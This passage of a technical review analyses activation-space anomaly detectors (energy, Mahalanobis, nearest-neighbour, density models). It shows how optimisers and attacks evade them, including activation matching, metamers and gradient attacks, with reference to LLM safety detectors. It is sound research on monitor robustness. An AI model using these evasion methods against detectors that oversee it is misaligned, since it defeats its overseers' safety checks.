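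An optimiser that accounts for the detector can raise the probe's score without being flagged, even when moving straight along the probe would push the energy above the detector's threshold. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, each of which is also a class logit, the probe's score is minus their sum, and the detector flags energies above -3. At (4, 4), the score is -8 and the energy is -4.69. Moving straight along the probe to (0, 0) raises the score to 0 but also raises the energy to -0.69, so the detector flags the activation. At (4, -4), the score is also 0, but the energy is about -4, so the activation passes. At (4, -100), the score is 96 and the energy is still about -4.

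The same method works in any number of dimensions. If $w$ and some class weight vector $v_i$ are scaled to the same length, moving the activation along their sum raises both the probe's score and the class logit without limit, unless the two vectors are exactly opposed. The rising logit keeps the energy low. An energy detector therefore doesn't bound a linear probe's score unless every class weight vector points in exactly the opposite direction to $w$. Like the $\sqrt{t}$ formula, this assumes that the optimiser can choose the activation. In a layer of non-negative activations, for example, no input could reach (4, -4).

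### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result about inputs. A ReLU network, whose units output the larger of their input and zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where each logit plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line. If no two classes have the same linear function in any region, then for almost every $x$ the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

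The theorem is about class probabilities, and energy does better than they do when all the logit lines slope downwards. The class whose logit falls most slowly still takes nearly all of the probability, but the energy rises without limit, so the detector flags the input. If the highest line slopes upwards, the energy falls without limit and the detector passes the input. An optimiser set to raise a logit searches for inputs of this second kind.

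Hein and colleagues note that the theorem needs unbounded inputs, and pixel values have a fixed range. For images, the theorem is therefore a reason to worry about how such networks extrapolate, but it doesn't prove that a high-confidence image exists in a given direction. They also show that a radial basis function network avoids this behaviour. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, so all the logits approach zero far from the data. The energy then approaches $-\log K$, or -2.3 for ten classes, and an energy detector would flag such inputs if its threshold were lower than that.

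### Four ways to estimate a density

A density detector's unfamiliarity value is $-\log p(z)$, where $p$ is the fitted probability model, or a quantity that stands in for it. Four kinds of estimate are common:

- A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussian components, each with its own mean, covariance and weight. An activation is familiar if at least one component gives it a high density.
- A kernel estimate places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on every stored training activation and averages them. An activation is familiar if it lies under many bumps.
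- A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored activation. A short distance implies a high local density.
- A normalising flow is an invertible network $g$ trained to turn activations into samples from a standard Gaussian. The log density of $z$ is the Gaussian log density of $g(z)$ plus a correction, $\log |\det \partial g / \partial z|$, for how much $g$ stretches or compresses space around $z$.

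The Mahalanobis detector belongs to the first family because it assumes that activations follow a mixture of Gaussians, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains. In Lee and colleagues' version, all the components share one covariance matrix.

Giving each mixture component its own covariance changes how far an optimiser can move activations without being flagged. Suppose a mixture in 100 dimensions has two equally common clusters, and one has half the standard deviation of the other in every direction. The tighter cluster's density at its centre is $2^{100}$ times as high. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector accepts activations up to about 11 standard deviations from the centre of the wide cluster. For the tight cluster, the limit is about 16 of its own standard deviations, and almost no familiar activations from that cluster are flagged.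 Relative to each cluster's spread, the optimiser can therefore move activations further from the centre of the tight cluster, even though that cluster appears to be the better understood of the two.

The nearest-neighbour detector limits how high the linear score can go. An activation that passes has at least $k$ stored activations within the threshold distance $r$, so its score cannot exceed the $k$-th highest stored score by more than $r$ times the length of $w$. This limit gives less protection in high dimensions, where $r$ is large because even familiar activations lie far apart. Suppose that activations are Gaussian with 512 dimensions and unit variance, that the detector stores 50,000 of them, and that $k = 1$. A rough calculation puts $r$ near 29 at a false positive rate of 5%. The highest stored score is about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so an optimiser that starts from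 that activation can reach about 33 standard deviations, compared with 23.8 for the Mahalanobis detector.

Real activations probably leave less room. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, studied language models using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In some of their models, an activation has 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has about 16,000 features, roughly 100 of which are active for a typical input. Similar inputs largely share their active features. If activations vary in so few ways locally, neighbours are closer together than in the Gaussian example and $r$ is smaller.

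Chen and colleagues fitted detectors to the activations of safe inputs alone and tested whether they flagged unsafe ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 76% to 91% across six language models. Their two new methods had the best unsupervised results on four of the six. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 97% to 99%.

The two methods have different weaknesses. One groups the safe inputs into clusters, keeps only the features that are most often active, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre over those features. Changes in the other features affect only which centre is nearest, so an optimiser could greatly raise a score that depends on them without being detected. The other method rebuilds the activation from the features it keeps and uses the error as the unfamiliarity value. It would detect a change in a discarded feature but could miss one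 that makes a kept feature very strong, provided that the autoencoder rebuilds strong activations as accurately as weak ones. These weaknesses follow from the formulas, but a search through real prompts might not be able to exploit them.

Nearest-neighbour detectors also performed poorly in Gursoy and Mansard's tests of attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Their average AUROC was between 55% and 59%, compared with 80% to 90% on ordinary unfamiliar images. This is probably because an attack that changes an image's classification from dog to cat moves its activation from one familiar cluster towards another, and the stored activations include many from cat images.

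### High density and typicality

An activation can have a high density without resembling the training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 heads will almost certainly never occur, because sequences with roughly 60 heads, which statisticians call typical, are far more numerous.

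The continuous version of this occurs with a Gaussian, where familiar activations lie in a shell around the mean. In 512 dimensions, the density at the mean is about $e^{256}$ times the density in the shell, so a density detector gives its best possible score to the mean, even though familiar activations almost never come near it.

A typicality test instead flags an input whose log density is far from the average for familiar data, in either direction. For a single Gaussian, this adds a lower limit on the Mahalanobis distance, but that limit does not exclude the activation with the highest score.

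### When unfamiliar images have higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that generative models that estimate the density of images can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. In Liu and colleagues' later experiments with the same two datasets, a normalising flow on pixels had an AUROC of 64% and another generative model 43%, compared with 91% for energy. The generative models estimated densities of pixels, so these results don't carry over directly to densities of activations.

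Some researchers attributed the problem to poor density estimates, and others to the difference between density and typicality. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that the problem would remain even if the model's density estimates were exact.

Their argument starts from a principle. Whether something is an anomaly is a fact about the thing itself, so with unlimited data, a detector should reach the same verdict however one chooses to encode that thing, as long as the encoding loses no information. Densities violate this principle. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes $x$, the new density is

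$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\, \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The density falls wherever $f$ spreads points apart and rises wherever it squeezes them together. For example, a positive measurement might have a density of 2 at the value 0.1 and 0.5 at the value 2, so 0.1 looks more familiar. Taking the logarithm of the measurement changes these densities to 0.2 and 1, which reverses the order even though no information has changed.

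Le Lan and Dinh describe a re-encoding that spreads the data evenly over a cube, so that every point has the same density and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell the points apart. Another re-encoding can give the points almost any density ranking by changing a single coordinate. Requiring the encoded data to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this, because a local rotation can swap a familiar point with an unfamiliar one without changing the overall distribution. They also built an image in which a few white pixels stand out among many near-black ones. The white pixels fall within such a small range of values that their density equals that of the near-black ones, and a perfect density model would flag only a particular shade of dark grey.

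One reply, from another paper of the same period, is that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap at all. The true density of CIFAR-10 photographs would then be zero at any image of a house number, and a high likelihood there could only be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere, so the estimation-error conclusion rests on an assumption that is hard to defend. The two papers agree that no test can work against every possible kind of outlier.

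Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers don't choose encodings to confuse their detectors, but reply that nobody chose the usual encodings to suit density estimation either. The same is true of activations, whose coordinates come from training on some other task. Linear changes of coordinates are harmless because they multiply all densities by the same number, but successive layers of a network usually differ by more than a linear change. A density threshold therefore has no guaranteed connection with unfamiliarity, even though many detectors get good results on natural data. The missing guarantee matters more when someone relies on the threshold to limit the error of an optimised score.

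Le Lan and Dinh regard density ratios as more promising. Re-encoding multiplies the densities of the familiar data and a chosen background by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. However, somebody has to specify the background, which is in effect a guess about what anomalies look like. The relative Mahalanobis distance, with its unguarded directions, is such a ratio.

An energy detector can become one too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a large collection of other images, which reduced the average share missed on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the two training collections. Let $q$ be the probability that such a classifier gives to "familiar", and let $m_{\text{in}}$ and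 $m_{\text{out}}$ be the target energies for familiar and other images. The ideal energy is

$$E = q\, m_{\text{in}} + (1 - q)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

This energy never falls below $m_{\text{in}}$, and since a logit cannot exceed $-E$, no logit can exceed $-m_{\text{in}}$. That would be the upper limit that the ordinary energy detector lacks. But the proof applies only to the ideal solution on inputs that the two collections cover. An optimiser may reach inputs outside both, where training does not constrain the energy.

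### What the gradients offer

The gradients of the detectors above lead an optimiser to different places.

| Detector | Gradient of the unfamiliarity value | Where following it downhill leads |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $-\sum_i p_i \nabla f_i$ | Towards higher logits for the likely classes |
| Gaussian mixture | $\sum_j r_j\, \Sigma_j^{-1}(z - \mu_j)$ | Towards the means of nearby components |
| Gaussian kernel estimate | $(z - m)/\sigma^2$ | Towards an average of nearby training activations |
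| Nearest neighbour | $(z - z_{(k)})/\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$ | Towards the $k$-th closest training activation |
| Normalising flow | Computed by backpropagation | Towards any nearby peak of the fitted density |

Here $r_j$ is the probability that the activation came from component $j$, $m$ is an average of the training activations that gives the nearest ones most weight, $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored activation.

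Energy differs from the other detectors because its gradient can coincide with that of the concept score. Suppose a designer tries to keep a search close to familiar data by maximising $f_k - \lambda E$. Once class $k$ has nearly all of the probability, the gradient of this objective is close to $(1 + \lambda)\nabla f_k$, so the term meant to penalise unfamiliarity instead increases the reward for the score.

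With the other detectors, the score and the unfamiliarity value eventually conflict, but the optimiser can use the detector's gradient to delay this. It can take the direction that raises the score fastest and remove the component along the detector's gradient. A small step in the remaining direction still raises the score and leaves the unfamiliarity value almost unchanged. With hundreds of dimensions, removing one direction usually slows the rise in the score only slightly, unless the two gradients are nearly parallel.

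Some detectors appear not to give an optimiser a useful gradient. A kernel estimate involves terms such as $e^{-400}$ for a distant activation, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so a naive program computes a gradient of zero. Computing with logarithms restores the gradient. The gradient of a nearest-neighbour detector jumps whenever a different stored activation becomes the $k$-th closest. If $k = 1$, however, an optimiser with access to the stored activations could aim for one that has a high score.

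Gursoy and Mansard measured how much detector gradients help an attack on real images. Their own detector combines a version of energy with two other signals: how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and how much the answer varies when the image is flipped or cropped. The attack took 40 small steps, each combining a gradient that promotes misclassification with one that lowers the detector's value, and changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. Without the detector's gradient, between 16% and 77% of the images, depending on the classifier, were misclassified and escaped the detector at a false positive rate of 5%. With the best weighting of the two gradients, between 86% and 99% did.

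The ordinary energy score missed at least 99% of the same altered images, although the attack had not targeted it separately. Giving the detector's gradient too much weight made the attack succeed less often. At the highest weight tried, only 15% to 24% of the images met both conditions, presumably because the search was weighted so heavily towards making images look familiar that it often failed to change the classifier's answer.

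## Different inputs with the same activations

A detector in activation space receives an input only as an activation, or as logits computed from one. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ share that activation, they get the same verdict:

$$h(x) = h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; d(h(x)) = d(h(x'))$$

This holds for any formula $d$ and any threshold. A better covariance estimate or density model cannot separate the two inputs, because the detector gets the same activations for both. If the detector uses several layers, the activations have to match at each of them.

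The limit undermines a guarded concept score if three premises hold:

- Networks discard information, so that different inputs can share an activation.
- Some of the discarded information decides whether the concept still applies.
- An optimiser can search among the inputs that share an activation.

Suppose they all hold and the concept is "dog". An optimiser can take a photograph with a high dog logit and search for a noise image with the same activation. Both images then get the same score and pass the detector, although the noise shows no dog. The noise can't score higher than the photograph, because the logit is computed from the shared activation. A higher score requires either an activation that no familiar input has, such as the $z^*$ of the Mahalanobis detector, or a score that depends on something the detector doesn't take as input.

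### Whether networks discard information

Image classifiers map many different inputs to the same activations. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, count the possible inputs and activations of ResNet-18, a common classifier. Its input has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, which makes $2^{1,204,224}$ possible images. Its last activation has 512 values of 32 bits each, which allows at most $2^{16,384}$ vectors, so many images must share an activation. In a single linear layer $z = Wx$ with fewer outputs than inputs, adding any nonzero vector $\eta$ with $W\eta = 0$ changes $x$ but not $z$, however long $\eta$ is.

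Liang and colleagues use a counting argument to conclude that unfamiliar images probably cover almost the whole activation space. The argument assumes that the activations of these images are distributed uniformly at random, which may not hold for a real network, so it doesn't prove that a noise image shares an activation with a photograph.

Language models are a serious exception to the premise that different inputs can have the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the difference between their activations is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because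 at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations. Random initialisation therefore avoids that set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

In experiments consistent with this, they found no collision in any of six models among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found none at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. The pairs that were hardest to separate also moved closer together, per differing token, as prompts grew longer.

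The proof assumes exact real numbers. With 4,096 activation values of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so by the same counting argument some must collide. More importantly, a detector can fail without an exact collision, because it accepts a whole region of activation space and two prompts with different activations can both lie inside it. The theorem shows that the activation contains the information needed to tell prompts apart, but it doesn't show that a particular distance or density uses that information.

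### Discarded information that matters

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied an invertible network, which turns an image into a vector of the same size and can run backwards from the vector to the image. The first entries of the vector, one per class, serve as the logits. The classifier ignores the rest, so the network discards information only at this final step. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, an ordinary classifier.

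They took the logits from one image and the ignored entries from another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_{\text{logits}}, \tilde z_{\text{ignored}})$$

The resulting image looked like the one that supplied the ignored entries, but its 1,000 logits were exactly those of the other image. An energy detector uses only the logits, so it would give the resulting image and that other image the same score. A gradient search produced approximate matches of the same kind on ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, so the effect isn't limited to invertible networks.

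Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. To test this, they added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 74% of test images once the pixel was removed. As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to read the class from the ignored entries, and trained the network to prevent that. This reduced the invertible network's error on images without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

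People can judge more directly whether inputs with matching activations show the same concept. Feather and colleagues (2023) generated "metamers", synthetic inputs optimised to reproduce a natural input's activation at a chosen layer, and asked participants to name what they saw. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that images matched at early layers remained somewhat recognisable, while those matched at deep layers looked like noise and people classified them at close to chance. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately perturbed images among the training examples, improved recognition more than the other remedies Feather and colleagues tried, but did not make the metamers fully recognisable.

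*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these methods test whether an activation is atypical, when the user wants to know whether the input is. Only a few activation dimensions are useful for detecting atypical inputs, and a model trained only on familiar data usually cannot identify them.

### Finding a match

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how little an image has to change to take on another's activation. They start from a source photograph $I_s$ and choose an unrelated guide photograph $I_g$. The search then solves

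$$\min_I \; \lVert h(I) - h(I_g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

With $\delta = 10$ on a scale of 255, the altered image is nearly indistinguishable from the source. In a late, 4,096-value layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the search closed an average of 88% of the distance between the source's activations and the guide's. The network then assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 cases.

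"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" also tested whether the new activations were outliers, an early test of the idea behind these detectors. In 71% of cases, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide among the training images of the predicted class. A Gaussian fitted to activations around the guide gave the altered image a likelihood typical of natural images nearby. A nearest-neighbour or local density detector would therefore have had little basis for flagging the altered image. Networks with random weights were also vulnerable, so training alone can't be the cause. The search sometimes failed, particularly on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where it needed changes large enough to make traces of the guide visible.

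Liang and colleagues applied the same idea to starting images far outside the training support (a chest X-ray, a lung scan and random noise). They changed each one to bring its activation close to that of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while limiting the total change to the starting image. For most photographs, the average remaining error was less than 0.1% of the largest value in the target activation. A detector based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of exactly 50% when the starting image was noise, and 63% to 65% when it was one of the two medical images, so the matches were not perfect.

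They then attacked the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This version averages distances from several layers, so the search matched the activations of all those layers at once. The search started from noise, and the resulting inputs still looked like noise.

| Familiar data | AUROC, plain distance | AUROC, with the input nudge |
|---|---|---|
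| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 37.7% |

The small change that Lee and colleagues make to the input improves detection on natural images, but here it lowered the distances of the noise images so much that the detector usually ranked these images as more familiar than real photographs. Matching only the detector's final value, without matching any activations, is even easier.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while leaving a layer's response unchanged. At every layer, the images it found were further from the reference than the gradient-based metamers.

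Text is harder to search because prompts are discrete. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to recover 100 prompts from their activations in GPT-2 Small. An established gradient-guided prompt search recovered none. Their own method, which tests tokens one position at a time against the activation at that position, recovered all 100, but it finds the original prompt rather than a different one with matching activations. Neither result measures how close a misleading prompt's activations can get to a chosen activation, which matters because a detector accepts anything within its threshold. The evidence for all three premises together therefore comes from images.

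### Feature collapse and its remedies

Different inputs can also have the same activations without anyone searching for them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes "feature collapse", in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones. In its two-dimensional example, an unconstrained network trained to separate two clusters of points maps the plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated region ends up in the same place as one of the clusters.

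Their main case is deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's activations into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training objective contains the penalty $\log |K + \sigma^2 I|$, where $K$ records how similar the training activations are and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. The penalty shrinks as the activations become more alike, so the network can directly lower its training loss by moving them closer together.

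The proposed remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between activations roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps the network smooth enough to generalise. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to enforce these bounds. A penalty on the gradient is simple but makes training unstable. An invertible network can guarantee both bounds but uses much more memory. They chose the third way, which is to limit the size of each layer's weights and use residual connections, which help preserve a layer's input by adding it to the output.

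With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, one method's AUROC rose from 49.8% to 95.9% and another's from 87.6% to 95.8%. The comparison also changed the network architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The house-number images had not been optimised to produce the same activations as CIFAR-10 images.

The lower bound can't hold everywhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and their network's activation has 640, and any continuous function from a 3,072-dimensional region into 640 dimensions must give some different inputs the same activation. The constraint can protect the neighbourhood of the data, where it also improves ordinary detection, but an optimiser can search outside that neighbourhood.

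### Reading more of the input

Reading more layers helps a detector less than one might expect. In a network that runs as a single chain, each layer's activation is computed from the previous layer's, so inputs that match completely at one layer also match at all later ones. Additional layers do help if the detector reads only summaries of them, as the Mahalanobis method does by averaging each channel over the whole image, because each summary is another condition the optimiser must meet. In Liang and colleagues' test, noise images came close enough to meeting all these conditions to pass the detector.

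A detector might work better if it read the activations of several networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to late layers of several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, whereas those matched to a single network don't. Using several networks seems to cancel out the quirks of each. However, Liang and colleagues matched the logits of six adversarially trained networks at once with images that looked like noise, and the detector's AUROC was 50%. The difference may arise because a network has far fewer logits than late-layer activations. Even when a search returns recognisable images, unrecognisable ones with the same activations may also exist.

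Earlier layers preserve more information about the input. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites findings that the early layers of image networks are largely invertible. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments with $\delta = 10$, the search removed only 34% of the distance to the guide at CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, compared with 88% at the late one. That second layer has 186,624 values, more than the image itself, and a covariance matrix for it would have about 35 billion entries. Engineers would have to summarise the layer's activations, which would again discard information. Distances at such a layer are also closer to distances between pixels, which are only weakly related to what an image shows.

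Detectors based on reconstruction can distinguish inputs that have the same activation. An autoencoder compresses an input to an activation and rebuilds the input from it, and the detector flags inputs that differ too much from their reconstruction. If a noise image has the same activation as a photograph, the autoencoder rebuilds the photograph, which differs greatly from the noise. Liang and colleagues note that their attack would make such an image easier to catch, but they left the experiment to future work. This method works only if the detector compares the reconstruction with the input. Chen and colleagues' detector for language models rebuilds the activation instead, so it can't distinguish inputs that share one.

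An optimiser that accounts for the reconstruction would search for unfamiliar inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds well. Limiting the autoencoder's capacity makes such inputs rarer but does not eliminate them. The measure of difference is also a weak point, because a slight deformation can make two scans of the same heart differ greatly pixel by pixel. Liang and colleagues also failed to break a detector that fits Gaussian mixtures directly to pixels, but they point out that such mixtures are hard to fit in high dimensions.

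### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors allows as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

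They prove that this fails in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose a region contains 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and a detector must accept or flag the whole region. Accepting it causes fewer errors than flagging it if unfamiliar inputs make up less than a quarter of the inputs the detector receives, and more errors if they make up more than a quarter. Familiar examples contain no information about that share, so collecting more of them can't determine which choice is better.

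Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. For the fully connected networks and score thresholds studied, including energy scores, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital activations meet that condition, but with $2^{16,384}$ possible vectors, this does not help in practice. A more useful result is that when unfamiliar data always stay at least a fixed distance from familiar data, even a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error under further mild conditions.

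For a detector in activation space, these conditions apply to activations. Noise and photographs are far apart as images, so the positive result would cover them if the detector worked on pixels. After a search like Liang and colleagues', the two have nearly identical activations, with no useful minimum distance between them. A network that discards information can therefore make an easy detection problem unlearnable.

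*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to common evaluation metrics, and several impossibility results remain. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. That standard seems fair for natural data, but it suits an optimiser less well, because the search determines which case the engineers face after they have chosen their examples and fitted the detector.

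## Experiments that change only the detector's verdict

Liang and colleagues hid noise images from the detector by copying the activations of a photograph. A more direct attack lowers the detector's value itself. It starts from an unfamiliar image $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; d(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

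The budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. Most of the experiments below use projected gradient descent. This method computes how $d$ depends on each colour value, moves every value a fixed step in the direction that lowers $d$, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. A budget of 1/255 allows only the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, which people cannot see.

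These experiments test whether a search can steer the detector's value, which it must be able to do to raise a concept score without triggering the detector. The objective does not include a concept score.

### Garbage images, 2018

The paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector also contains an attack on it. Lee and colleagues searched for "garbage images" by minimising the squared distance between an image's activation and the mean activation of a chosen CIFAR-10 class, without limiting how much the image could change. One version used only the last layer before the logits, and the other used the layer at the end of each block of the network.

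The search had full access to the class means and the covariance. Lee and colleagues considered this a strong assumption, because an attacker needs information about the training data to compute them. The objection is reasonable for an outside attacker, but a designer who includes the detector's value in a system's objective gives the optimiser this access.

The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the target class. The Mahalanobis detector still separated them from real CIFAR-10 photographs better than three other detectors did, and the input nudge improved the separation a great deal. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to the attack.

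That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Beating three other detectors on a set of images doesn't rule out an image that gets under the threshold. The search may also have targeted the wrong quantity. In its full form, the detector adds up distances from several layers, with weights that a logistic regression learns from examples. Suppose there are four layers, each with a weight of 1, and the detector flags totals above 200. If an unfamiliar image has a distance of 100 at each layer, a search that cuts the last distance to 10 leaves a total of 310, so the detector still flags the image.

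The version that attacked several layers avoids this problem, but its objective as described has no layer weights, so the optimisation may have focused on layers that hardly affect the verdict. A regression can even give a layer a negative weight, and then lowering the distance there makes the image look less familiar to the detector. Lee and colleagues don't specify which examples they used to set the weights for this test. If garbage images were among them, the regression could have been fitted to detect this particular attack.

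Lee and colleagues' search was probably too weak or badly aimed. Starting from something other than a photograph was probably not the obstacle, since Liang and colleagues' noise images defeated the same kind of detector. Although a successful attack would have proved that an image with a low value exists, this failure shows only that the search didn't find one.

### Starting from natural images

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) pointed out that work on unfamiliar inputs had assumed nobody was trying to deceive the system, while work on adversarial examples had started only from familiar inputs. The paper combined the two in "out-of-distribution adversarial examples", which are unfamiliar inputs altered so that the classifier confidently assigns them to a class of the attacker's choice. If the detector simply uses the highest class probability, an attack that makes the classifier confident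 also changes the detector's verdict. A Mahalanobis detector computes a separate score, so testing it properly requires an attack on that score.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) ran such an attack on the detector's final combined output, including the layer weights, rather than on the distance to one class mean. They altered unfamiliar inputs to pass the detector and familiar inputs to be flagged. In their self-driving car example, an altered mailbox passes the detector and the classifier takes it for a stop sign, while an altered stop sign is flagged and the car ignores it. The search took ten steps with a budget of 1/255, and the results below are averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

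| Familiar data | AUROC, no attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.3% | 70.5% | 26.4% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 17.9% | not reported | not reported |

The attack's gradient computation left out the detector's small change to the input, so the attack wasn't fully adapted to the detector. Other detectors did no better on CIFAR-10. When the highest class probability was used as the detection score, AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3%. Of the detectors tested, the one that did best without an attack used a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of other images. At a 5% false positive rate, it missed 4% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 99% under attack. Chen and colleagues also proposed a training method that recovers much of the lost performance.

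At 1/255 the AUROC on traffic signs was still 70.5%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the altered traffic signs also accepted every altered unfamiliar image. The detector must therefore have rated more than one in twenty altered signs as less familiar than any of the unfamiliar images.

Attacking both familiar and unfamiliar images makes the detector's figures look worse than they would against an optimiser that only has to get one unfamiliar input past it. Suppose familiar images score 4, unfamiliar images score 7, and an attack can shift any score by 2. Lowering only the unfamiliar images' scores brings them to 5, still above 4. If the attack also raises the familiar images' scores to 6, the ranking reverses.

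### One direction at a time

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, measured the two directions separately. They tested four models that predict a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. Its parameters act like counts of the examples seen for each class, so an unfamiliar input should get low counts and a widely spread distribution. PostNet computes these counts from a density estimated by normalising flows, which makes it the closest of the four to a density detector. The attack changed the distribution's spread, measured by differential entropy, without regard to the predicted class.

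Kopetzki and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which resembles AUROC, but the score expected from random guessing depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel value. For a CIFAR image with values between 0 and 1, changing all 3,072 values by 1/255 gives a length of about 0.22.

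| Length of the change | PostNet, only unfamiliar images altered | PostNet, only familiar images altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| 4.0 | 18.1% | 16.4% |

Altering only the unfamiliar images was therefore enough to ruin detection, which answers the concern about Chen and colleagues' two-sided test, at least for this kind of model. At the largest budget, two of the other models levelled off at 15.4% in both directions, which suggests that the ranking was completely reversed. PostNet did only slightly better, so estimating a density gave little protection on images.

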